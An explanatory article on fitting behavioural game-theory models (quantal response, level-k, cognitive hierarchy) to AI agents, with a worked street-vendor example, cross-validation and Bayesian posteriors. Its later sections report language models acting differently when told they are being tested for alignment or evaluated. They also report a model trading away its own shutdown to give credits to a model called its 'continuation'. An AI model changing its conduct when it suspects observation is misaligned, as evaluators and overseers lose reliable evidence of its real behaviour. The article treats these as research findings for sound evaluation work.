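# Held-out prediction and parameter plausibility in behavioural models of AI agents

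## What does a behavioural model say about an agent, and what are its parameters meant to measure?

Behavioural game theory studies how people actually choose in games, which are situations where each party's gain depends on what the others do. Classical game theory assumes ideal players and usually predicts a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player could gain by changing only their own. Real players often do something else, especially the first time they play a game. To capture this behaviour, economists and psychologists write behavioural models, which are rules that turn a game's description and the values of a few parameters into a probability for each action. The parameters have names like "precision" or "mean number of thinking steps", and researchers tend to read a fitted value as a fact about the player.

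Researchers now fit these models to AI agents as well. Here, an AI agent means a language model together with its prompt, sampling settings and any tools, treated as one player. A behavioural model of such an agent can be judged on whether it gives high probability to choices not used to fit it and, separately, on whether its parameters take values that make sense given their names.

### A game and a rule for predicting it

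A normal-form game consists of a set of players, a finite list of actions for each, and a utility function for each that gives the payoff for every combination of actions. The players choose once and at the same moment, so nobody can learn, bargain or retaliate. Wright and Leyton-Brown (2013), in *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games*, write a behavioural model of such play as

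$$\Pr(a \mid G, \theta),$$

the probability of action $a$ in game $G$ when the parameters have the values $\theta$. The game changes from one prediction to the next while $\theta$ stays fixed, and this is why a model fitted on some games yields predictions for others.

A small example will serve for every model below. Two street vendors each choose between a busy square and a quiet side street, without knowing where the other will go. The payoffs to one vendor, in cents per customer, are:

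| | Other vendor in the square | Other vendor in the side street |
|---|---|---|
| **Square** | 10 | 40 |
| **Side street** | 20 | 20 |

If the other vendor goes to the square with probability $p$, the square is worth $40 - 30p$ cents on average and the side street is worth 20, so the square is better when $p$ is below 2/3. The game has a symmetric Nash equilibrium in which each vendor picks the square with probability 2/3, because both places are then worth the same on average.

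### Errors that grow rarer as they grow costlier

People make mistakes, but they make fewer of them when mistakes are expensive. The usual way to write this down is the logit form of quantal best response. A player $i$ who expects the others to play $s_{-i}$ chooses action $a_i$ with probability

$$s_i(a_i) = \frac{\exp[\lambda\, u_i(a_i, s_{-i})]}{\sum_{a'_i} \exp[\lambda\, u_i(a'_i, s_{-i})]}.$$

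The parameter $\lambda$ is the precision. At $\lambda = 0$ the player picks at random, and as $\lambda$ goes to infinity the probability that the player takes the best action goes to 1.

Suppose a vendor expects the other to toss a coin. The square is then worth 25 cents and the side street 20. With $\lambda = 0.2$ for each cent of payoff, the five-cent advantage becomes $0.2 \times 5 = 1$, and the vendor goes to the square with probability $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or 73 per cent. At a tenth of that precision, the probability would be 52 per cent, and at ten times the precision, the vendor would almost certainly go to the square.

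The meaning of $\lambda$ depends on where one thinks the noise comes from. A common interpretation, used in *Homogeneity Bias*, is that $\lambda$ measures the player's "degree of rationality". In *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018) say the noise can come from limits on the player's reasoning or from influences on the choice that the researcher cannot observe. They add that economists more often have the unobserved influences in mind. On that view, a low $\lambda$ may only mean that the payoff table leaves out something the player cares about, so it is not evidence that the player is careless.

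Either way, a value near zero would surprise anyone who had watched the player choose the options that paid more. It would most surprise users of step-by-step reasoning models, because these models commonly assume that players respond almost perfectly to those who reason fewer steps, as Wright and Leyton-Brown note.

A value of $\lambda$ means nothing without its units, because multiplying all payoffs by a constant changes the formula's output, although adding a constant does not. A precision of 0.2 for each cent describes the same behaviour as a precision of 20 for each dollar. To pool data from ten experiments, Wright and Leyton-Brown converted every payoff to expected cents. (Their example of converting $\lambda$ between units divides by 100 where the formula requires multiplying.) *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), a study of language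 models, instead rescales the payoffs available against a given opponent action to run from 0 to 1, so that $\lambda$ is comparable across games of different size. Unlike conversion to cents, this rescaling rules out the possibility that players take more care when more is at stake. Even when the units are settled, Goeree and colleagues see no prior reason why a precision that predicts well in one experiment should do so in another with different subjects and payment rules.

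So far only one vendor has been thinking. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, closed the circle by having every player respond quantally to every other player's actual, noisy play. A quantal response equilibrium is a set of strategies $s^*$ with

$$s^*_i = QBR_i(s^*_{-i}; \lambda) \quad \text{for every player } i,$$

where $QBR$ is the quantal best response above. For the vendors at $\lambda = 0.2$, the symmetric solution of $p = 1/(1+e^{-0.2(20-30p)})$ is about 0.60, which lies between the coin toss and the Nash value of two thirds. The model has a single parameter and describes odd people: all of them err, yet each knows exactly how often the others err. Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri (2012), in *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking*, a survey of the field, object that if equilibrium reasoning is taxing, this kind is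 doubly so, and doubt it as an account of how anyone thinks.

### A limited number of steps

Level-k models do not assume that players' beliefs about each other are correct. A level-0 player does not reason about others and, in nearly every application, picks uniformly at random. A level-1 player responds to level-0 play, a level-2 player to level-1 play, and so on. If every response is perfect, the level-1 vendor chooses the square, expecting 25 cents there and 20 on the side street. The level-2 vendor expects the other vendor to be at the square, so it chooses the side street, where it expects 20 cents instead of 10. The level-3 vendor chooses the square again.

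To fit data, a model needs a mixture of levels and some room for error. The version that Wright and Leyton-Brown test has levels 0, 1 and 2 and four parameters:

$$\Pr(a_i \mid G, \theta) = \alpha_0\, \pi_{i,0}(a_i) + \alpha_1\, \pi_{i,1}(a_i) + \alpha_2\, \pi_{i,2}(a_i).$$

Here $\alpha_\ell$ is the share of players at level $\ell$ and $\pi_{i,\ell}$ is their strategy. The shares add up to 1, so only two of them are free. The other two parameters are the error rates $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$ for levels 1 and 2. Level-0 players choose evenly among all actions. A player at level $k$, where $k$ is 1 or 2, takes a best response with probability $1-\epsilon_k$ and otherwise chooses evenly among the remaining actions, regardless of payoff. The error rates are meant to measure accidental mistakes, so they should be small. In a game with two actions, an $\epsilon_1$ of one half would make level-1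 players indistinguishable from level-0 players.

Crawford and colleagues treat level 0 primarily as a level-1 player's naive guess about what others will do, so no actual person need play that way. They report that the estimated share of level-0 players is usually zero or small, with most players at levels 1 and 2 and perhaps some at level 3. An estimate that put a third of the population at level 0 would be surprising on this view.

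Researchers agree less about why a player stops at a given level. Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, point to working memory. Each further step requires all the computations of the steps before it, so fewer people take it. Crawford and colleagues think people stop mainly because they expect others to go no further, though they call the evidence inconclusive. When the opponent changes, a player's level should stay much the same if it measures capacity, but should change if it measures a belief about the opponent.

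The cognitive hierarchy model of Camerer and colleagues changes what a player believes. A player who takes $k$ steps responds to a mixture of all the lower levels in their true proportions, while ignoring anyone who thinks as far or further. If $f(h)$ is the share of players who take $h$ steps, the player's belief about that share is

$$g_k(h) = \frac{f(h)}{\sum_{\ell=0}^{k-1} f(\ell)} \quad \text{for } h < k, \qquad f(k) = \frac{e^{-\tau}\tau^k}{k!}.$$

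The second expression is the Poisson distribution. It follows from the working-memory argument if the ratio of $k$-step to $(k-1)$-step players falls in proportion to $1/k$. Everyone above level 0 chooses a best response, and players who find several actions equally good split evenly among them. The overall prediction is the sum of each level's prediction weighted by $f(k)$. The single parameter $\tau$ is the mean number of thinking steps.

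Camerer and colleagues suggest $\tau = 1.5$ for new games. At that value, about 22 per cent of vendors take no steps, 33 per cent take one and 25 per cent take two. A two-step vendor therefore believes that 40 per cent of the others choose by coin toss and 60 per cent go to the square. That puts the chance of meeting another vendor in the square at 80 per cent and the square's value at 16 cents, so the two-step vendor prefers the side street. Vendors who take three or more steps allow for the two-step vendors' choice and go to the square. Overall, the model predicts that 64 per cent of vendors choose the square, which is close to the equilibrium figure even though no vendor has reasoned about equilibrium.

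Because $\tau$ has a plain meaning, we can say which values are plausible. It should be between one and two for ordinary players and rise with training. Some of the original estimates fit this pattern. In the beauty contest game, where players pick a number and the one closest to a set fraction (often two thirds) of the average wins, Camerer and colleagues estimated 1.0 for a group of chief executives, 2.8 for portfolio managers and 3.7 for game theorists. Other estimates are less plausible. When they fitted $\tau$ separately to 60 matrix and entry games, half of the estimates fell between 0.98 and 2.21, but one was 15.9, which is more steps than anyone could hold in working memory, and a few were exactly zero. They explain three of the zeros. In those games, many people chose the equilibrium action, which no number of thinking steps leads to. The model fitted best when it treated everyone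 as choosing at random, so a $\tau$ of zero there does not show that the players did not think.

### Joining the two ideas

Quantal level-k, or QLk, which goes back to Dale Stahl and Paul Wilson in 1994, combines levels of reasoning with costly errors. It has three levels and the following rules:

$$\pi_{i,0}(a_i) = \frac{1}{|A_i|}, \qquad \pi_{i,1} = QBR_i(\pi_{-i,0}; \lambda_1),$$

$$\pi_{i,1(2)} = QBR_i(\pi_{-i,0}; \lambda_{1(2)}), \qquad \pi_{i,2} = QBR_i(\pi_{-i,1(2)}; \lambda_2).$$

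Player $i$ has $|A_i|$ available actions. The level shares $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ weight the three rules as before, and three precisions bring the total to five parameters. Two of these precisions describe how level-1 and level-2 players respond to payoffs. The third, $\lambda_{1(2)}$, is the precision that level-2 players ascribe to level-1 players, and the model allows this belief to be wrong.

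The level-0 vendor goes to the square half the time. With all three precisions set to 0.2 for each cent, the level-1 vendor goes there 73 per cent of the time, as worked out above. A level-2 vendor who knows this values the square at $40 - 30 \times 0.73$, or about 18.1 cents. That is about 1.9 cents less than the side street, and multiplying the unrounded difference by 0.2 gives 0.39. The level-2 vendor therefore goes to the square with probability $1/(1+e^{0.39})$, or 40 per cent. With perfect responses, the level-2 vendor never went there, but noise at both levels leaves only a mild preference for the side street. If a fifth of vendors are at level 0, half at level 1 and the rest at level 2, QLk predicts that 59 per cent will be in the square.

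$\lambda_{1(2)}$ should roughly equal $\lambda_1$ if it measures how precise level-2 players think level-1 players are, since players who can reason about others presumably have some idea of their precision. Stahl and Wilson preferred a looser reading, in which a level-2 player may be thinking of level-0 players too. A mix of level-1 players and level-0 players, who choose at random, behaves much like a group of less precise level-1 players. For example, if level-2 vendors believe that 40 per cent of the others are level 0 and 60 per cent are level 1, they expect 64 per cent in the square. They would expect the same if they believed that everyone else was level 1 with a precision of 0.11 instead of 0.2. In both cases they go to the square 54 per cent of the time. A value of $\lambda_{1(2)}$ well below $\lambda_1$ is therefore natural on the looser reading but strange on the first, while a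 value well above $\lambda_1$ would be strange on both.

The quantal cognitive hierarchy, QCH, puts that mixture into the model openly. Each player responds quantally to the true mixture of all lower levels:

$$\pi_{i,m} = QBR_i(\pi_{-i,0:m-1}; \lambda),$$

where $\pi_{-i,0:m-1}$ is the average play of levels 0 to $m-1$, weighted by their shares. When the levels follow a Poisson distribution and everyone has the same precision, two parameters remain, $\tau$ and $\lambda$, with the same intended readings as before. This form is Poisson-QCH.

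### Predicting choices and describing the agent

At the parameter values used above, quantal response equilibrium predicts that 60 per cent of vendors will choose the square, QLk predicts 59 per cent and Poisson cognitive hierarchy predicts 64 per cent. A planner who only wants to know how crowded the square will be can use any of the three, but they give contradictory descriptions of how vendors choose. Quantal response equilibrium assumes that all vendors have correct beliefs but make errors in choosing. Poisson cognitive hierarchy assumes that 22 per cent choose by coin toss and the others respond perfectly to mistaken beliefs. Data from this one game could hardly distinguish the models, but data from many games can, because their predictions then diverge.

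Prediction requires only good probabilities, so a model can be useful for it whether or not people really take the number of steps that $\tau$ implies. Camerer and colleagues give the example of the stag hunt, a game in which choosing "high" pays 1 if everyone does so and nothing otherwise, while choosing "low" pays a sure amount $x$. Both all-high and all-low are equilibria for any group size. With $x$ at 0.4, a one-step player facing one opponent who chooses at random has an even chance of success and goes high. With two such opponents, the chance drops to a quarter and the player goes low. Players who take more steps make the same choices. With $\tau = 1.5$ the model predicts 89 per cent high in pairs and 89 per cent low in threes, which agrees with the experimental finding that larger groups fall into the worse outcome more often. *General Social Agents* (2025) uses the same value of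 $\tau$ to compute predictions mechanically for many variants of a game in which players request between 11 and 20 units of money and earn a bonus for asking for exactly one less than their opponent. These predictions serve as a benchmark for forecasts of human play.

Using a model to describe an agent requires more than accurate prediction, because the parameter values are themselves the findings. Wright and Leyton-Brown observe that most earlier work aimed to describe, and chose the parameter values that best fit existing data. They instead scored models on unseen choices, and only then checked whether the best model's parameters made economic sense. QLk predicted best among the established models, but some of its parameter values did not fit their intended interpretations. A later paper, *Models of Level-0 Behavior for Predicting Human Behavior in Games* (Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016),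 gives one reason for caution, which is that the precision parameter has to account for both people's errors and the model's own. If the model wrongly assumes, for example, that level-0 players choose uniformly in a game with an action that is plainly bad for everybody, the fitted precision can make a player seem insensitive to payoffs.

### Why fit such models to AI agents

Researchers fit behavioural models partly to compare agents, since a level or a precision summarises choices from dozens of games in a number that can be compared across systems. *CHBench* (2025) fits cognitive hierarchy models to language models by maximum likelihood to rank their strategic reasoning. It also tests whether a model keeps the same level against different opponents, which bears on whether a level reflects the model's capacity or its beliefs about its opponents. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural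 Games* (2026) uses level-k terms to track how instruction tuning, sampling temperature, numerical compression and task framing affect an agent's play. In *The internal anatomy of strategic choice in large language models*, Ferraz, Houf and Ferrea (2026) place four language models and human players on one scale of fitted depth, but warn that this depth describes choices and does not show that a model internally reasons that far.

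The other motive is forecasting, which becomes more important as agents act for people in dealings with other people and other agents. Most of those dealings will be in situations nobody has tested, so a model that can predict behaviour in new games is more useful than a record of past behaviour. The outcomes of most concern are conflicts and failures to cooperate. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020), a research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk, was an early call for such work. It proposed extending behavioural game theory experiments to interactions between humans and AIs, especially to damaging failures such as threats, and left open whether classical or behavioural game theory would better predict how advanced systems behave.

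Clifton also recognised that the problem involves the human player as well as the machine. People in experiments tend to assume that their counterparts reason less deeply than they do, and they may drop that assumption when they face a computer they believe to be highly intelligent. If Crawford and colleagues are right that levels reflect beliefs about others, the human player's parameters would then change too.

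## How is a model tested on choices it has not seen?

Researchers test a behavioural model's predictions by fitting its parameters to some choices and then checking how much probability it assigns to others. Wright and Leyton-Brown did this for the models described above, using data from ten published experiments. Most of their procedure can be used for AI agents, but parts of it depend on facts about human subjects that are not true of language models.

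### Fitting on some games and scoring on others

The ten studies contain 142 two-player games and 13,863 choices. Most of the games are payoff tables with no story attached, and 108 of the 142 give each player three actions. Because the games were one-off, it did not matter who had played whom, and each play gave two observations.

Converting the payoffs to expected cents required care because the studies paid people in different ways. In several studies, each point gave a 1 per cent chance of a cash prize. In another, a point was worth 40 cents, but the experimenters paid for only one of 18 games, drawn at random, so its expected value was about 2.2 cents.

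Wright and Leyton-Brown then split the games at random into ten parts, with each study spread evenly across them. They fitted each model to nine of the parts by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the parameter values that make the observed choices most probable:

$$\hat\theta = \arg\max_\theta \prod_i \prod_j \Pr(a_{ij} \mid G_i, \theta).$$

Here $a_{ij}$ is the $j$-th choice observed in game $G_i$. With the parameters fixed at $\hat\theta$, they calculated the probability the model assigned to the choices in the tenth part. They repeated this until each part had served once as the test, then averaged the results, a procedure called ten-fold cross-validation. Because the result can depend on how the data are split, they ran ten rounds with a new random split each time, fitting each model a hundred times in total. They called one model significantly better than another when the 95 per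 cent confidence intervals of their averages did not overlap. These intervals reflect only the variation between random splits, so they do not measure how the ranking might change with ten other experiments.

Splitting the data by game, rather than by individual choice as in an earlier version of the work, makes the test harder. If 50 people play a game and 45 of their choices are in the training data, the model has already been fitted to how people play that game, and predicting the other five is easy. When the whole game is held out, the model must predict choices from only the payoff table and its parameters. Someone who played several games can still appear in both training and test data, so the procedure tests predictions for new games, but not for new people.

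The models were scored by likelihood because accuracy measures only how often the option a model rates most likely is chosen. Suppose that 60 of 100 street vendors go to the square and 40 go elsewhere. One model gives the square a probability of 60 per cent and another gives it 95 per cent. Both rate the square as more likely, so both have an accuracy of 60 per cent. But the first model makes the data about seven times more probable than coin-tossing would, while the second makes them about $10^{23}$ times less probable, because it gives only a 5 per cent chance to the choice that 40 vendors made.

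The real comparison also used uniform random play as its baseline. On the pooled data, Poisson cognitive hierarchy assigned the held-out choices a probability about $10^{90}$ times that of random play, and QLk about $10^{109}$ times. These ratios grow with the number of choices, so they can only be used to compare models on the same dataset.

QLk predicted best overall, although another model did significantly better in four of the ten studies. Level-k and Poisson cognitive hierarchy performed almost identically on most datasets. Quantal response equilibrium tended to do well on the same studies as noisy introspection, Goeree and Holt's model in which guesses about other people's reasoning get noisier with each step. Level-k and cognitive hierarchy beat these two models on the pooled data but lost to them in five of the individual studies. This mixed result had led Wright and Leyton-Brown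 to suspect that limited reasoning and costly errors are separate phenomena. QLk includes both, and its success supports that idea. However, QLk had no significant lead on the 21 games whose only equilibrium requires players to randomise.

In 82 per cent of the games, every Nash equilibrium gave zero probability to an action that someone chose, which makes the likelihood of the whole dataset zero. Wright and Leyton-Brown therefore added a chance of random play. Where a game had several equilibria, they also tried using the one that best matched the test data. Even with this advantage, Nash equilibrium predicted significantly worse than QLk on the pooled data and in six of the ten studies.

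### Why a good fit is not enough

A flexible model can fit chance patterns in the training data that do not recur in other games. Wright and Leyton-Brown found that a model's rank on the training data matched its rank on the test data only 45 per cent of the time, and that the two ranks differed by 1.5 places on average. One eight-parameter variant of QLk ranked fifth on the training data and fourteenth on the test data. Although these models are small by the standards of machine learning, a researcher who relied on training fit would often have chosen the wrong one.

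A cheaper remedy is to fit every model to all the data and penalise those with more parameters. The two best-known penalties are the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria:

$$\text{AIC} = 2k - 2\ln \hat L, \qquad \text{BIC} = k \ln n - 2 \ln \hat L.$$

Here $k$ is the number of parameters, $n$ the number of observations and $\hat L$ the highest likelihood the model can reach. Lower AIC and BIC values are better. An extra parameter improves the AIC if it makes the data at least 2.7 times as probable. For the BIC, the factor is $\sqrt n$, or about 118 for 13,863 choices.

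Wright and Leyton-Brown object that both criteria's guarantees hold only as the amount of data grows without limit. They also say that the BIC applies only when one model is a special case of the other. Many statisticians would dispute the second point, since they routinely use the BIC to compare unrelated models. A more practical problem is that neither penalty depends on which choices came from which game, so a parameter that helps only with the games already in the data can pass both tests.

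### Which score to report

Wright and Leyton-Brown recommended log-likelihood because they had no better measure, but conceded that its units mean little and that its values cannot be compared between datasets. *How to Evaluate Behavioral Models* (d'Eon, Greenwood and colleagues, 2023), which they later co-wrote, sets out conditions that a score should meet. A prediction that is closer to the truth than another on some actions, and no further away on the rest, should get the better score. The score should not depend on the number of participants if the proportions choosing each action stay the same. It should improve when the data move closer to the prediction, and it should be zero when the two match exactly.

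Most common scores fail at least one of these conditions. The examples below come mostly from d'Eon and colleagues. Lower scores are better in all of them, and six of ten players defect and four cooperate unless stated otherwise.

| Score | What happens |
|---|---|
| Error rate | Predicting that everyone defects scores 0.40, which beats the 0.48 for predicting the exact 60–40 split. |
| Negative log-likelihood | A perfect prediction scores 2.9 with ten players and 5.8 with twenty. |
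| Cross-entropy (the same, per choice) | A 60–40 prediction scores 0.29 when it is exactly right and a better 0.24 when nine of ten defect. |
| Brier score | The same 60–40 prediction scores 0.48 when right and 0.36 when wrong. |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence | Any prediction that gives zero probability to an action somebody took scores infinity, however good it is otherwise. |
| Squared L2 error | The 60–40 prediction scores 0 when right and 0.18 when nine of ten defect. |

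Squared L2 error meets all the conditions. It is the sum of the squared gaps between predicted and observed shares, $\sum_a (f_a - \bar p_a)^2$, and d'Eon and colleagues recommend it for reporting results. They do not object to fitting parameters by likelihood, but they argue against using it as the final measure because the usual argument for it assumes that one of the candidate models is true, and a model with two or five parameters almost never is.

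Squared error barely penalises a model for underestimating the probability of a rare action. If an agent takes an action 1 per cent of the time and a model predicts 0.1 per cent, the squared error is less than 0.0002, but each occurrence of the action lowers the model's likelihood tenfold relative to a correct prediction. Anyone forecasting rare but damaging choices should therefore report a log score as well.

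### A thousand replies are not a thousand subjects

d'Eon and colleagues assume that each observation comes from a different person, so the spread of choices includes differences between people. A thousand replies to one prompt come from a single language model reading the same words each time, and their spread reflects only the randomness of its sampling.

Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, shows how misleading this can be. He gave six current language models a matching-pennies game from one of the ten studies, in which one player wins by matching the other's choice and the other wins by mismatching. He wrote twelve versions of each prompt, varying the letters used for the actions and the order in which they were listed. When the prizes are symmetric, every behavioural model described so far predicts an even split, whatever its parameter values, and the pooled replies were evenly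 split. But Google's Gemma 4, playing the matching role with reasoning switched on, chose the first-listed action in all 1,440 replies. The split was even only because Foster had listed each action first in half of the prompts. A behavioural model would score almost perfectly on these pooled data without accounting for the listing order, which alone determined Gemma's choices.

Statisticians correct for this kind of repetition with the design effect, which *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies to tests of language models:

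$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}.$$

Here $m$ is the number of replies per prompt and $\rho$ measures how alike replies to the same prompt are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. In *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of sycophancy in Gemini models, $\rho$ was 0.171, so 8,830 responses carried about as much information as 1,716 independent ones. A thousand replies to a single prompt would carry less information than six independent ones at this $\rho$, and only as much as one reply for Gemma 4 in the symmetric game.

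Sampling more replies to the same prompt gives a more precise estimate of how the agent answers that prompt, but little information about how it will answer the next one. Raising the sampling temperature does not help either. Foster found that it made replies more varied and pushed them towards an even split, but that variety comes from a setting the researcher chose. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) uses a sounder rule, treating a prompt, its paraphrases and every reply to them as a single unit. When the aim is to predict play in new games, those replies should therefore be all in the training set or all in the held-out set. The BIC is also hard to use here, because a researcher can increase $n$ at will by sampling again.

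### What to hold out

A test should hold out whatever will be new when someone relies on the prediction. For human players, that was the game. For an AI agent, it could also be the size of the payoffs, the wording, the opponent or the version of the language model.

New payoffs in a familiar game are the easiest test to set up and usually the least demanding. They can still expose a problem with units, because no money changes hands and a "cent" is only a word in the prompt. When Foster raised all the prizes tenfold, no AI model's average share of choices moved by more than 4.4 percentage points. A logit model with a fixed precision per dollar would predict choice probabilities much closer to 0 or 1 at the higher stakes, so it would fail a test that held out the larger prizes.

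A behavioural model should also be tested on prompt wordings left out of the fitting, because nobody can tell beforehand which agents are highly sensitive to wording. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, ran twelve small open-weight language models through classic experiments and varied how the prompts presented them. Changes that left the information the same, such as using a table instead of a sentence, shifted behaviour significantly in only 8 of 71 comparisons, but some of those shifts were very large. Swapping the order of two actions lowered one language model's cooperation by 58 percentage points.

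The description of the other player can matter just as much. Perrault and Wilder (2026), in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, asked language models to divide credits between themselves and another model in a simulated economy. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol often accepted its own shutdown to give the other model 10,000 extra credits when the prompt called that model its "continuation", but almost never when an otherwise identical description called it a "fork". A model fitted to choices with one kind of player may therefore poorly predict choices with another, even when the payoffs are the same.

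Results also go out of date when developers release new versions. In Bin Tareaf's repeated prisoner's dilemma, Qwen1.5-7B cooperated in 7 per cent of rounds, while Qwen2.5-7B, a later model of the same size from the same laboratory, cooperated in every round. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) reports that scores rose and fell between versions with no steady trend, and that two of its seven models were already out of service. It also found that software had recorded default values as choices when it could not read a reply, an error that can make an agent look very predictable because a default never varies. Tools count as part of the agent too. Without a random-number generator, all six of Foster's models responded strongly to their own prize in the matching role, although equilibrium play would not respond to it. With a generator, Claude Haiku 5.5 almost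 stopped responding to its own prize, while Gemma 4 rarely used the tool when the prizes were unequal and hardly changed.

A researcher can hold out both games and wordings when testing a model. Suppose there are 40 games, each in 12 wordings, and the researcher fits the model to 36 of the games in nine of the wordings. The strictest test uses the other four games in the other three wordings. If the model predicts badly there, the researcher can check its predictions for the new games in the old wordings and the old games in the new wordings to see which change causes the errors.

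### Games the agent has already read about

The ten studies behind Wright and Leyton-Brown's data date from 1994 to 2009, and textbooks discuss many similar games. A language model was probably trained on text about these games, including how people played them. If it reproduces that play, a behavioural model built for people will predict its choices well in famous games but may fail in unfamiliar ones. Cross-validation over famous games cannot reveal this failure, because the language model was probably trained on text about the games in both the fitting and test sets.

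*CHBench* takes the opposite view, that classic games leak nothing because each is a class of games with many possible payoffs. It adds 11 randomly generated games to four classic ones. But a model can memorise a script for a class of games. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) reports perfect accuracy on textbook games and a sharp drop on freshly generated payoff tables. Adding solved examples to the prompt cut success on two-by-two games from 34 to 10 per cent, which suggests that the models were matching templates.

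Bin Tareaf tested whether models were following familiar scripts by changing the payoffs of well-known games so that the usual behaviour was no longer the best choice. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split 100 points and the other accepts or rejects the offer. A rejection normally leaves both with nothing, but the altered game gave the responder 40 points for rejecting, so any offer below 40 was worth turning down. Of the twelve models, only the one with reasoning training set its threshold at 40. Qwen3-32B rejected offers of up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, which is close to where people usually start accepting in the ordinary game. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma altered so that cooperation always earned more, the same model cooperated for nine rounds and then defected in 32 per cent of final rounds, as if it were following the familiar pattern of defecting at the end.

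These results come from small models and may not hold for the strongest current ones. But they show why changing the story or the numbers is not always enough, and why some test games should give the remembered answer a lower payoff. Asking the agent whether it recognises the game cannot replace such games, since Bin Tareaf found that recognition did not predict behaviour.

### Agents that act differently when tested

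Even testing a model on new games may give little evidence of how well it predicts an agent's choices in deployment if the agent behaves differently when it believes someone is testing it. Laboratory prompts often reveal the test. Foster's, for example, open with "You are taking part in a decision-making study". When every prompt in a dataset has such an opening, it appears in both the training and test data, so the held-out score does not measure how well the model predicts choices made without it.

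Chupilkin (2026) measured the effect of one such cue in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*. He asked 20 language models to rate from 0 to 100 how willing they were to start a war. The 32 scenarios covered every combination of high and low values for five factors, including the chance of success and the number of civilian victims. In half of the runs he added the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values". This sentence lowered average willingness from 20.7 to 7.3, and willingness fell in all 20 models.

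The cue changed the weights as well as lowering the answers, so a behavioural model could not correct for it with one extra parameter, as it could for a uniform drop. The chance of success was the most important factor for 17 of the 20 models without the cue but for only eight with it, while civilian victims became the most important factor for the other 12. A behavioural model fitted to the answers given under the cue could predict held-out scenarios of the same kind well and still have the wrong weights for answers given without it. The experiment shows that a single sentence about testing can change the rule a researcher is trying to estimate, though it used a rating task and an unusually blunt cue. Chupilkin does not claim that any model was being deceptive.

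Perrault and Wilder also saw a change in their credit game, where GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3 cooperated less when the prompt said they were in an evaluation that would run many times. That prompt also defined success as the average number of credits earned, so the models may have been responding to the goal rather than to being tested. Researchers cannot simply discard the replies in which an agent mentions a test. In a sample of 400 replies, GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned one only four times, although some of the prompts had said outright that it was in an evaluation.

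A better check is to fit a behavioural model to an agent's choices in games that the agent is told are part of a study, then score the model's predictions when the same payoffs appear in an ordinary working task that doesn't mention a study. This is hardest to do for high-stakes tasks, where it matters most. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that many of the risks evaluators care about arise only in high-stakes tasks that language models probably do not yet perform, so an agent can infer from the task itself that it is being tested.

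## What does a posterior distribution show that a best fit does not?

Maximum likelihood gives a single best-fitting value for each parameter. It does not show how much worse other values fit, and sometimes very different values fit just as well.

Suppose that 64 of 100 street vendors go to the square and a researcher fits a Poisson cognitive hierarchy model to their choices. If the mean number of thinking steps, τ, is 1.59, the model predicts 64 per cent, which matches the data exactly. But it also predicts 64 per cent when τ is 0.33 or 2.66, because raising τ makes some vendors switch from one place to the other and others switch back. The share of vendors who choose by coin toss is 72 per cent when τ is 0.33, 20 per cent when it is 1.59 and 7 per cent when it is 2.66. A fitting program would report whichever value of τ its search reached. Watching more vendors play the same game would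 narrow the confidence interval around each value without ruling out the other two.

Wright and Leyton-Brown warn that if a parameter does not affect predictive accuracy, maximum likelihood sets it to an arbitrary value, and a researcher would be wrong to draw economic conclusions from that value. They therefore calculate a posterior distribution, which gives the probability of every parameter value given the data. The posterior is wide when the data do little to constrain the parameter. A shortage of data therefore cannot explain a posterior that is narrow but centred on an implausible value.

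### From likelihood to posterior

Let $D$ be a dataset of games $G_i$ and choices $a_{ij}$. The prior, $p_0(\theta)$, is the probability the researcher gives to each parameter value before seeing the data. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior:

$$\Pr(\theta \mid D) = \frac{p_0(\theta)\,\Pr(D \mid \theta)}{\Pr(D)}.$$

Each observation consists of a game and a choice, and the chain rule of probability separates the two:

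$$\Pr(G_i, a_{ij} \mid \theta) = \Pr(a_{ij} \mid G_i, \theta)\,\Pr(G_i \mid \theta).$$

Experimenters pick their games without knowing $\theta$, so $\Pr(G_i \mid \theta)$ is just $\Pr(G_i)$. If the choices are independent of one another once $\theta$ is fixed, the probability of the dataset is the product of these terms. Neither $\Pr(G_i)$ nor $\Pr(D)$ depends on $\theta$, so both drop out as constants:

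$$\Pr(\theta \mid D) \propto p_0(\theta) \prod_i \prod_j \Pr(a_{ij} \mid G_i, \theta).$$

The double product is the likelihood, which the fitting procedure maximises. If the prior is flat, the posterior is the likelihood rescaled to total 1, and its peak is the maximum likelihood estimate.

The independence assumption is rough, because many subjects played several games and one person's choices tend to be similar. Treating those choices as independent makes the posterior too narrow. Wright and Leyton-Brown (2012) acknowledge in *Behavioral Game Theoretic Models* that the derivation also assumes a single true parameter value for all games.

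### Calculating it

With one parameter, a researcher can try every value on a fine grid. For τ, Wright and Leyton-Brown calculated the likelihood at 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 10, then divided each likelihood by their sum. The grid covers the whole range, so this method cannot miss a second peak far from the first. But the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of parameters, and a grid this fine would need about five trillion points for the five parameters of QLk.

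For models with several parameters, they used Metropolis–Hastings sampling, which concentrates on the regions where the posterior is high. The sampler starts at some parameter values $\theta$ and proposes nearby values $\theta'$. If proposals are equally likely in both directions, it moves to $\theta'$ with probability

$$\min\left(1,\; \frac{p_0(\theta')\,\Pr(D \mid \theta')}{p_0(\theta)\,\Pr(D \mid \theta)}\right)$$

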